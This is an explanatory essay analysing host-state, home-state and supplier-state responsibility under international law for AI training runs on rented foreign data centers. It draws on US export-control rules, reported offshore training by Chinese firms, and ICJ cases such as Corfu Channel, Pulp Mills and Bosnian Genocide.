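# Host-state and home-state responsibility for AI training on rented foreign compute

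## Training AI on rented computers abroad

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until its output fits a large body of text or other data. A company can rent the chips from a data center abroad, send over its data and code, and bring home a finished model that fits on a few hard drives.

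Chinese companies train AI on rented computers in Southeast Asia because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. American companies also go abroad. OpenAI, for example, is building in Abu Dhabi. The practice involves several governments in the same training run. One hosts the computers, another is home to the company that ordered the training, and a third controls the export of the chips. If the training turned out to be dangerous, it is unclear which government would be responsible or which could stop it. It is also unsettled whether training a very capable model can breach international law at all, so arguments about responsibility have to start by assuming a breach.

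### The layers of a data center

A single training run can involve six parties, which may be of different nationalities. The first provides the land and electrical power. A government that controls building permits and the grid can slow or stop a project at this stage, before anyone has installed a chip. The second party owns the building, including its cooling and backup generators, and may be a property company that doesn't run the servers. The third owns the chips, often bought with borrowed money. The fourth is the operator, which keeps the machines running and sells time on them. The fifth is the tenant, which pays for that time and decides what to run. The sixth is the tenant's parent company, if it has one, which may be in another country. In that case, the tenant named on the contract may be a small local subsidiary with no say over the model.

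The big American cloud companies often control the building, the chips and the operation themselves. Elsewhere, different firms control these layers, and ownership changes. DayOne, which runs data centers in Singapore, in Johor in southern Malaysia and in several other places, began in 2022 as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data center company. Asia Times reports that it took its present name in 2025 and that GDS keeps a 25% stake after several rounds of fundraising. Whether DayOne counts as a Chinese operator depends on whether the test is its address, its management or its shareholders.

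### What the tenant rents

A tenant can rent little more than a room with electricity, or a service in which someone else manages nearly everything, and the arrangement determines what each party can see.

| | Space for one's own servers (colocation) | Whole machines (bare metal) | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | The tenant, or a firm that finances them | Usually the operator | Usually the operator |
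| What the operator controls | Doors, power, cooling, network lines | Also the hardware, which it installs, repairs and can withdraw | Also storage, user accounts and the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| What the tenant controls | The machines and everything on them | Everything from the operating system up | Its own code, data and settings |
| What the operator sees in the ordinary course of business | Power draw, heat, volume of traffic | Also which machines are busy or failing | Also who logs in, how many chips a job takes and how long it runs |

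An operator can cut the power under any of these contracts, but it is harder for the operator to know what work this would stop. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means. Operators can also control where work happens. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, lists settings that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already use to confine processing to particular regions.

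US export rules discourage Chinese companies from colocation, in which a tenant installs its own servers in a rented hall, because the tenant must take delivery of the chips and the rules restrict that delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. BIS confirmed that a license requirement dating from 2023 covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a license to receive the chips, much as ByteDance would in Beijing. If a Malaysian or American company receives the chips and sells ByteDance time on them, this requirement does not apply to ByteDance, because it has not received the chips.

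Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that renters face limited allocations, cross-border delay, little freedom to customize the system and sometimes a queue. An American company that owns its cluster can tune the software closely to the hardware and reserve all of it for one long training run.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and the hard drives

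In the best-known example, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, citing two people with direct knowledge. The Irish Times also published the report, as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The Chinese companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies.

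Suppose one of these leases is for a site in Malaysia. The land, power and permits are then Malaysian. A company from outside China, perhaps from Singapore or the United States, owns and operates the building. Nvidia designed the chips, which reached Malaysia under US export law. The tenant is Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, or one of its subsidiaries. Alibaba's engineers know what data and code the model uses, how training is going and what the trained model can do. The operator knows that a large customer has kept many chips busy for a long time. Malaysian officials know that the building draws a lot of power. US officials may have export records that show where the chips went, but those records contain nothing about the model.

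China already bars its companies from moving private data out of the country, so they train models in China when the training requires a Chinese client's own records. DeepSeek was also an exception to the practice of training abroad, because it had built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans and trained at home.

A few months earlier, in June 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported a cruder version of the same trade, in which four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times's retelling, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center, and the trip did not appear to break any law. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told the same outlet that a Chinese company cannot import the chips, but it can export its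 data, train the model and import the finished model.

The published accounts do not identify a prohibition that covered the drives, which smuggling would require, but some of the coverage still treated the trip as a crime. The full title of OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, also includes the phrase "smuggled data". The monitor's summaries are machine-written. The entry also lists a Malaysian news story, published days after the first report, about a ministry looking into an alleged breach.

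Chip smuggling is separate from leasing and plainly illegal. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Such diversion delivers the chips themselves to a user or place that the export rules exclude, whereas leased chips stay where they are. BIS's enforcement arm seems to accept this distinction. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, its review in the summer of 2026 listed countries with black markets separately from countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed has come under suspicion on both counts, though it denies illegally diverting chips.

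### How much of this goes on

There is no reliable total for how much US computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the amount unknown and calculates what it could be. She projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026. Because that base is so small, renting the equivalent of about 3% of American capacity could raise China's supply by more than 60%.

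Tan cites two deals that give a better sense of the scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

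That may be slightly too dismissive. A common marker for a frontier-scale training run, one large enough to produce a model near the most capable of its time, is 10^26 operations. A B200 performs at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 2,300 chips would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, which is possible but too slow to be competitive. Tencent's 15,000 chips would take about three months.

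In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported the allegation in an August 2026 article, republished on Wallstreetcn, whose title translates as *The Risk for Chinese Companies Using Southeast Asian Computing Power Is Rising*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had just scored close to the best American models on several tests. If Kratsios is right, rented machines abroad have already helped train a model near the frontier.

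The figures for Southeast Asia are large, but they don't separate training from the everyday running of finished models, or Chinese tenants from others. Contracted data center capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing. A Chinese state research academy expected Southeast Asian computing services to pass $10 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Many of them have long-term commitments, since Tan puts the usual contract at five to seven years. In November 2026 other Chinese firms were hurrying to reserve capacity before Washington could cut off access, three people told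 Reuters in a story AsiaOne carried as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### Host state, home state and supplier state

The host state is where the data center is located. The home state is where the firm doing the training, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The supplier state is the one whose export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country, currently mainly the United States.

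In the Malaysian example, Malaysia is the host state, China is the home state and the United States is the supplier state. In Tencent's deal, the host is Japan, and the home and supplier states are again China and the United States. One state can also fill two roles. When OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates will be the host, and the United States will be both home and supplier.

The operator's nationality can involve yet another government. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. In such cases, the US government can regulate the operator as well as the chips. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that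 American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. The figure is rough because the data end in 2024 and the team could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

Researchers tend to leave out the tenant, the company that chooses to train a model on rented computers. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, divides control over AI computing into three levels: whose territory the data centers are on, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the firms that sell the chips. This division works well for a country worried about depending on foreigners, but it omits the tenant's home government, an obvious candidate for responsibility.

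### Why a law about goods missed rented computing

US chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly regulate items such as chips, servers, software and technical documents. A company may need a license to export a listed item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. In the Malaysian lease, the operator bought and installed the chips, and they stayed in place while Alibaba logged in, uploaded data and retrieved a model.

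BIS took a position on remote computing long before anyone was training large language models. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces it to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and did not otherwise receive the code, a license key or controlled technology.

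As Tan explains, BIS could have restricted remote use indirectly by attaching conditions to the licenses for exported chips, but it had not historically done so. It had even less control over remote use of chips in the United States, because selling chips to an American company there is not an export, and a Chinese company could rent those machines too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have narrowed the gap in controls abroad, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

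The industry took all this as permission. Nvidia told Wccftech, for *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, that the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Tan calls the rentals perfectly legal. Caijing, in an article on Wallstreetcn, agrees for most cases but lists exceptions that carried liability: renting controlled capacity without a license while on a US blacklist such as the Entity List, using a shell company to deceive the operator, and shipping the chips to China. The first exception is harder to explain than the other two, because if the regulations did not cover computing time at all, it is unclear what the license would have been for.

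In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. BIS (2026) described the rule as further aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the two had not matched. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Congress had evidently seen a gap, since the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access. The Senate had not acted on the bill by mid-November. On balance, the ordinary leases of 2025 look lawful under the rules of the time, though the US government may not concede this.

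### Responsibility, authority and pressure

People arguing about training AI abroad often conflate three questions: who is legally responsible for a training run, who has legal authority to act on it, and who can in practice be pressured to act.

A state is responsible only if it has broken one of its own obligations. A private company's conduct can make a state responsible only if the conduct is attributed to the state, meaning the law treats it as the state's own act, or if the state failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private parties within its reach. A data center's presence in Johor does not settle whether either condition is met for Malaysia.

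Authority determines whose law may govern the people and machines involved. It doesn't depend on wrongdoing, so Malaysia can inspect a data center even if no one there has done anything wrong. Richardson and colleagues describe two main grounds for authority. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there, and under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even abroad. Malaysia and China can therefore both have authority over the same training run. The United States relies on its control of the chips, and also on nationality if the operator is American.

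Richardson and colleagues point out that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center without gaining control of it. Its ability to obtain data or restrict the use of the machines depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states.

Pressure can work on a state that has broken no rule. In the November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. It could impose these without showing that Malaysia or Thailand has violated international law. Companies were affected before any government had time to respond. An industry source told Yicai Global on November 28 that Nvidia was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,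 Singapore and Thailand, and lenders were already holding up a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients.

These questions are separate but easy to confuse. Malaysia could cut the power to a data center, but it would be at fault for not doing so only if it had a duty to act and some way of knowing what the tenant was doing. The United States can penalize Malaysia for hosting Chinese tenants, but that ability alone gives it no legal right to decide what runs there. China has authority over Alibaba's engineers wherever the machines are, but a threat to withhold chips from Malaysia may do little to make Beijing use that authority.

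## The case for holding the host state responsible

The case against the host state rests on its control of the ground. It goes like this:

1. A state has exclusive authority over what physically happens on its territory.
2. So only the host can lawfully send inspectors into a data center, cut its power or seize its machines.
3. The host profits from the site through taxes, land deals, electricity sales and jobs.
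4. The host must therefore take reasonable steps when someone uses the site to harm other countries.

The host's authority is "exclusive" only in a limited sense. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues could identify a domestic operator for only 11% of non-US data center projects by investment value, so a host is often dealing with a foreign company that also answers to a foreign government. Washington could order an American operator in Johor to drop a customer, but it would need Malaysia's consent to send its own officers into the building. A host can give up some of this authority by agreement, as some do for data embassies, but otherwise the first two premises seem sound.

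The premise about profit is more a point about fairness than about law, and none of the main cases depends on it. Still, a government that earns money from data centers can afford to inspect them, and one that offered tax breaks to attract them can hardly claim to be uninvolved.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The legal basis for the conclusion is a case about naval mines. On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel.

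The dispute went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states. The *Judgment of 9 April 1949* did not establish who laid the mines. Albania had no navy, and although Britain suspected two Yugoslav ships, the court found the evidence too weak for so serious a charge. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania knew about the mines and did not warn the approaching ships. The court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. On this reasoning, a host could be responsible for a training run that it neither ordered nor supported.

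The duty to warn was modest. The court accepted that if someone had laid the mines the night before, Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping. But Albania could still have warned the ships its lookouts had already reported.

The court also ruled against Britain, finding that it had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines in November against Albania's wishes. Britain had pleaded self-help. The ruling supports the premise that only the host may act on its own soil. If a state that had just lost 44 sailors could not lawfully collect the mines itself, a state that fears a training run in Johor can't lawfully raid the data center and has to go through Malaysia.

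### Pulp mills and greenhouse gases

Albania's failure concerned a danger that was already in the water. Later cases deal with what a state must do before anything has gone wrong. In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay authorized two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, one for the Spanish company ENCE and one for the Finnish company Botnia. Argentina sued Uruguay, under a 1975 treaty between the two countries. (Spain and Finland were not parties to that treaty, so the case leaves open whether they had duties of their own.)

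In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ (2010) held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project before it goes ahead, if the project may do significant harm across a border. The state must also monitor the effects once the plant is running. Each state may decide what its assessment contains. Uruguay had sent Argentina its assessments only after authorizing the mills. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the joint river commission about their plans, but the court replied that this was no substitute for hearing from the government. A host that left its data center operators to answer other countries' questions might meet the same objection.

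According to an ICJ (2010) press release, the judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations, and by eleven to three that it had not broken its substantive ones, which included preventing pollution. The only remedy was the court's declaration of the procedural breach. So a state can break the law by licensing a project before consulting, even if nobody proves pollution, but the penalty may be slight.

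The court restated the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which is not binding but carries a lot of weight. A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from causing significant environmental damage elsewhere. This is a duty of conduct rather than result, so a state is responsible if it failed to take measures within its power, not simply because harm occurred. It must have suitable laws and enforce them. The more likely and serious the harm, the more the state has to do.

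Some governments had argued before the court that private companies produce the emissions, and that a company's conduct cannot be attributed to a state. The court answered that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate. It said that granting fossil fuel exploration licenses or subsidies, for example, might qualify. For a data center, the equivalents would be the building permit, the grid connection and the tax break. A claim against Malaysia over Alibaba's training there would therefore not require proof that Alibaba was acting on Malaysia's behalf.

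The rule in Corfu Channel is general, but the detailed duties to assess, monitor and consult come from environmental law on rivers and the atmosphere. A dangerous AI model is not pollution, and states disagree about how far these duties extend. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, shows the range of views. Costa Rica holds that the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm also covers non-physical harm done through information technology. Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities of any kind. Israel objects that the environmental rules suit something like a power plant, which the state controls or at least oversees, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized.

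Israel's distinction seems right for a hacker with a laptop, but applied to data centers it supports holding the host state responsible, because a data center has much more in common with a power plant than with the rest of the internet. A building that draws 100 megawatts needs land, permits and a grid connection.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that may threaten human existence, even without scientific agreement about the danger. It also argues that designers deserve more blame if they proceed when they cannot predict a system's effects. But the designers work for the tenant, often in another country, so the argument supports a duty on some state to regulate them but does little to show that the duty falls on the host state.

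### Rules written for servers

The closest thing to a rule about computers is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which independent experts set out how they think international law applies to cyber operations. Rule 6 sets out a general principle of due diligence, and Rule 7 covers what a state must do to comply. Ireland has adopted Rule 7 almost word for word, saying that a state must take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. An earlier version, quoted in ORF's *The responsibility to inspect*, covered "cyber infrastructure located in its territory", which would plainly include rented servers.

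Some governments have said how this applies to computers that foreigners use remotely. Norway, according to CCDCOE, draws no distinction between a culprit who is in the country and one who uses its infrastructure from abroad. The Netherlands holds that if an attack reaches it through servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not a state was behind the attack.

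Not every state accepts that due diligence is a legal duty. CCDCOE names twelve that treat it as binding, including Japan, Germany and Australia, and the African Union joined them in 2024. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm, and the United States has not found enough state practice to call it a general obligation. Singapore asked in 2021 for clarification of how much a state must know before the duty applies and what it must then do. *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle* (Patrick, 2019) argues that the manual's application of the principle is flawed, but that the principle is flexible enough for this to be repaired.

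A bigger difficulty is that the rules concern cyber operations, and an ordinary training run sends nothing harmful out of the data center. The rules would fit very well if a half-trained model began breaking into foreign networks from a data center in Johor, but they fit badly when the worry is that the run will eventually produce a dangerous model. In that case, the host's critics have to rely on the prevention duty from environmental law or assume that the training itself violates other states' rights.

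### What a host knows about its tenants

Suppose a host has never asked who rents its data centers. Can it plead ignorance?

In Corfu Channel, the ICJ refused to presume that a state knows about an unlawful act merely because it controls the territory where the act occurred. Control by itself doesn't shift the burden of proof either. But the state may have to explain itself, and it can't simply answer that it knew nothing. It may have to show how it used the means it had of finding out. Because the victim can't investigate on the other state's territory, the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

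The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946 and had once fired toward British cruisers. Its lookouts had orders to report every movement. Experts appointed by the court had a blacked-out boat sail past a coastal lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post could both see and hear it. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 meters of the shore and spent at least two hours in the area. Albania's behavior afterward also counted against it. It protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation, while Greece appointed a commission immediately. *Corfu Channel Case*, a commentary on the judgment, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point.

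A government that has never asked about data-centre tenants is in a different position from Albania. Its officials may know how much power a building draws, but they learn far less from that than they would from watching someone lay mines. A hall training a frontier model can look much like one answering chatbot queries, and whether even the operator can tell the difference is a technical question. On this evidence a court could hardly infer, beyond reasonable doubt, that Malaysia knew about a particular training run.

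The host may still be at fault for not asking. New Zealand holds that if a binding duty exists, only actual knowledge should trigger it, but this would give governments a good reason to avoid finding out. Norway, the Netherlands and the African Union also count what a state should have known, which Norway explains as what it would have learned in the normal course of events. A host could cite Norway's position that states need not monitor all cyber activity on their territory. But keeping a list of large tenants is not monitoring, since a government could require operators to record who rents more than a certain number of chips and who owns the renting company without looking at anyone's data. A host that has not done even this has a weak argument that it could not have known.

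The host's position is worse under the environmental cases. Due diligence there includes actively seeking the scientific information needed to judge a risk, and the climate opinion holds that a state fails to meet this standard if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The press reports of November 2025 about Alibaba and ByteDance would have given a host reason to start asking, even though they named no particular building and so could not have given it knowledge of a specific run. The main legal issue in the case against the host may be this difference between the Corfu Channel rule, under which knowledge triggers the duty, and the prevention rule, under which a sufficiently serious risk triggers a duty to find out.

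International agreements could settle whether host states are responsible by stating what is expected of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries might check each other's compliance with AI rules, suggests that a host government or cloud provider could reasonably be expected to notice violations sooner than an international inspectorate, and to report them. This expectation depends on reporting requirements and channels of communication, which hosts would first have to agree to.

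The case against the host is strongest once another state has warned it. Japan cites a credible notification as an example of what triggers the duty. The United States doubts that there is a general obligation, but believes that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps. A warning that identified the building, the tenant and the training run would therefore leave a host with few excuses under almost any reading of the law. In his July 2026 allegation about Moonshot, Kratsios named the company, the type of chip and the country. If the training violated someone's rights, Thailand could not simply have claimed ignorance. But the model was already finished, so Thailand could no longer have stopped the training.

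### A host with no technical staff

A small state may have no one who can read a training log, and the law makes allowances for this. Under the climate opinion, states with fewer resources are held to a lower standard, and a state that lacks the capacity to obtain and act on scientific information may not be in breach at all if it fails to prevent harm. Canada takes a similar view of cyber operations. It says a state with limited technical abilities need not respond to operations it failed to detect, but should respond once it knows about them.

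The allowance has limits. The ICJ added that a lack of means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and that the standard rises as a country develops. In the CCDCOE collection, Austria holds that due diligence includes building a minimum of government capacity.

A host state can plead lack of capacity only for judging whether a data center's training run is dangerous, which takes rare expertise. It doesn't need that expertise to ask an operator for its customers' names or to tell the grid company to disconnect a building. A small host can also refuse to license a site too large for it to supervise, or accept outside help, which Estonia lists among the ways a state might meet its duty.

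### One run in three countries

A tenant can complicate host-state responsibility by splitting a training run between countries. Suppose a company rents 15,000 B200 chips, the number in Tencent's deal, but places 5,000 each in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia and runs them for the three months needed to reach a combined 10^26 operations. Each site trains a copy of the model on a third of the data, and the sites regularly exchange model updates. Ignoring the time lost to slow connections, each country hosts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below frontier scale even though the combined run is not.

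The ICJ considered the same problem on a larger scale with climate change. It held that the combined effect of activities in several countries can create a risk of significant harm, even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share, and that states must assess such cumulative effects. An injured state may pursue each responsible state separately. By this reasoning, Thailand could not defend itself on the ground that it hosted only a third of the run.

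The comparison fails on evidence. The court could point out that science can determine each state's share of emissions and that states already report their emissions under a treaty. Rented computing has no equivalent. Each host sees a medium-sized job from one customer among many, and perhaps only the tenant knows that the three jobs form a single training run. A rule that applied to any site performing 10^26 operations would miss all three. To detect the run, each host would have to ask large tenants for the total size of their training runs, including the parts abroad, and compare answers with its neighbors. A host that asked and was lied to would probably have met its duty, since the duty concerns conduct.

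Splitting the run also weakens the host's control, which is where the argument started. Malaysia can switch off only the 5,000 chips it hosts, so the tenant could continue on the other 10,000 and finish later.

### Harm after the model has left

Suppose the training run takes place only in Johor, Malaysia, and ends in March. Engineers take the finished model to Hangzhou as a file, and nothing else leaves Malaysia. In September, someone in a third country uses the model to bring down a power grid.

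The Corfu Channel approach is hard to apply here because it depends on what the host could have done between learning of the danger and the moment of harm, and the host's chance to act ended in March. A duty to end cyber operations would not cover this case either, because there were none in Malaysia to end. Norway sees no legal basis for a general duty to prevent them.

The prevention duty is better suited to delayed harm. Under the climate opinion, states must consider the possible long-term effects of current activities, and a project's assessment may have to include its downstream effects. A state can also breach the duty before any damage occurs. If the duty covers AI at all, a host that licensed the site without any assessment was in breach before the attack.

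Compensation would be much harder to get. The injured state would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Malaysia's failure and the blackout, even though the tenant's decision to release the model and the attacker's decision to use it came in between. Malaysia could also argue that the tenant would otherwise have trained the same model in Thailand. Like Argentina, the injured state might well get only a declaration that the host had been in the wrong.

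## The case for holding the firm's home state responsible

The first argument for holding the home state responsible is that it keeps legal authority over the people who decide what to train, even after they leave the host state. In the Johor example, Malaysia lost its chance to act in March, when the engineers left with the finished model. In September, the company, its managers and the model file were still under Chinese jurisdiction.

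A home government can affect a foreign data center without entering it. It can require its companies to get a license for any large training run, wherever the machines are. It can fine a company that disobeys, prosecute the directors, block payments to the foreign operator and stop engineers from taking code or data abroad. If a company splits a run among several hosts, its home government can also ask it for the run's total size, which a host can't do.

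The home state also tends to gain the most. If Tencent trains models on the chips it has rented in Japan, the Japanese cloud provider earns $1.2 billion, and Tencent presumably expects the models to be worth more than that. And a rule that bound only host states would encourage firms to move. If Malaysia required a safety assessment, the next firm could rent chips in Thailand instead, and any government that wanted data centers would have a reason to require less than its neighbors. A duty that followed the firm would apply in both countries.

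These are good reasons to give the home state a duty, but they don't show that it already has one. To hold China responsible for a training run by Alibaba, another state would have to show either that the run was legally China's own act or that China had failed in a duty to supervise the company.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. International courts treat many of the Articles as binding custom, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under them, a private company's conduct is generally not attributed to the state. Articles 5, 8 and 11 contain the exceptions that matter most for AI companies.

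Article 5 covers companies that national law empowers to do some of the government's work. A private firm that guards prisoners, for example, exercises the state's power to detain people, so the state is responsible for how the firm uses that power. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when it makes an arrest but not when it sells a ticket, and training a commercial model is much more like selling a ticket.

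Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that broke the law.

Article 11 attributes conduct to a state that later adopts it as its own. Approval alone is normally not enough. Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders then decided to keep the hostages to put pressure on Washington. The ICJ held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

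The hardest term to apply in these rules is "control". In *Nicaragua* (1986), Nicaragua asked the ICJ to treat everything done by the contras, US-backed rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, as American conduct. The court refused, although the contras were heavily subsidized and highly dependent on the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

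The court applied the same test in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). Serbia had paid and equipped the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, because the evidence did not show that Serbia had directed the operation. It also declined to use a looser test of "overall control", which a UN war crimes tribunal had adopted in 1999. Even that test required a state to help plan or supervise a group's operations as well as pay for them.

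The court still held that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and did not use it. The case against an AI company's home state requires a duty like this one, which depended on influence and applied outside Serbia's borders. But Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, and no treaty imposes a similar duty for AI training.

### Private, state-funded and state-directed labs

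Suppose a Chinese lab's training run in Johor violates other states' rights. Whether China committed the violation depends on the lab's ties to the Chinese government.

None of the three articles applies if the lab is an ordinary private company. This is true even if the government licenses the company or has a policy of encouraging AI, because permitting an activity is different from directing it.

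The answer is probably the same if a state fund supplies half the lab's money and has a seat on its board. International law generally treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state. In one case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to bring it about. The case for holding China responsible would therefore be stronger if a Chinese fund used its vote to push through the Johor run than if it only collected dividends.

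If a ministry ordered the run, the home state's responsibility depends on what was unlawful. If training a model of that size is itself the violation, the order is enough to make the state responsible. But the violation may have been training without adequate safeguards, when the ministry had asked only for a better model. A state that gives lawful instructions is not usually responsible if a private company carries them out unlawfully. It would be responsible, however, if the ministry controlled the run in detail, for example by choosing the data and approving each stage.

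Article 11 could apply to any of these labs. A government that learned of the run, forbade the company to stop it and declared it national policy would probably have adopted the company's conduct. A minister congratulating the engineers would not be enough.

Outsiders will rarely see the ministry order or board vote that would show a government directed a firm's actions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open question how to tell whether a government is behind a company's violation, and even whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame. The press accounts of Alibaba's and ByteDance's leases describe commercial deals, so a claim against China over such a lease would have to rest on a failure to supervise the firm.

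*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states must protect people's lives from private labs as well as state-run ones, because human rights law binds states and places no direct legal obligations on companies. The article cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible for serious damage abroad from activities "originating in their territory or under their authority or effective control". The words "under their authority or effective control" could cover a home state whose company trains abroad, but the article applies the principle to AI developed inside a state's territory.

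### Rockets, seabed mines and fishing boats

Other industries also operate beyond their home states' borders, and treaties have put some of those states under a duty to supervise them.

Space law goes the furthest in making states responsible for private companies. Under the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty*, a state bears responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. A company's activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government therefore can't argue in its defense that a satellite belonged to a private firm, which would be a good defense under the ordinary rules of attribution. The provision was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

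The 1972 Liability Convention deals with compensation. Its "launching state" includes both the state that launches an object or procures the launch and the state whose territory or facility the launch uses. If the object causes damage on the ground, every launching state is liable for the full amount, even if it was not careless, and a state that pays can ask the others to contribute. A similar rule for AI would make China liable as the state that procured the training and Malaysia liable as the state that provided the site. (This assumes that a company's purchase counts as its government's, which is disputed even in space law.)

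Strict terms do not guarantee full payment. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. The comparison with AI is also limited because a satellite is a single object with a known launch, whereas anyone who obtains a model file can copy it and alter the copies.

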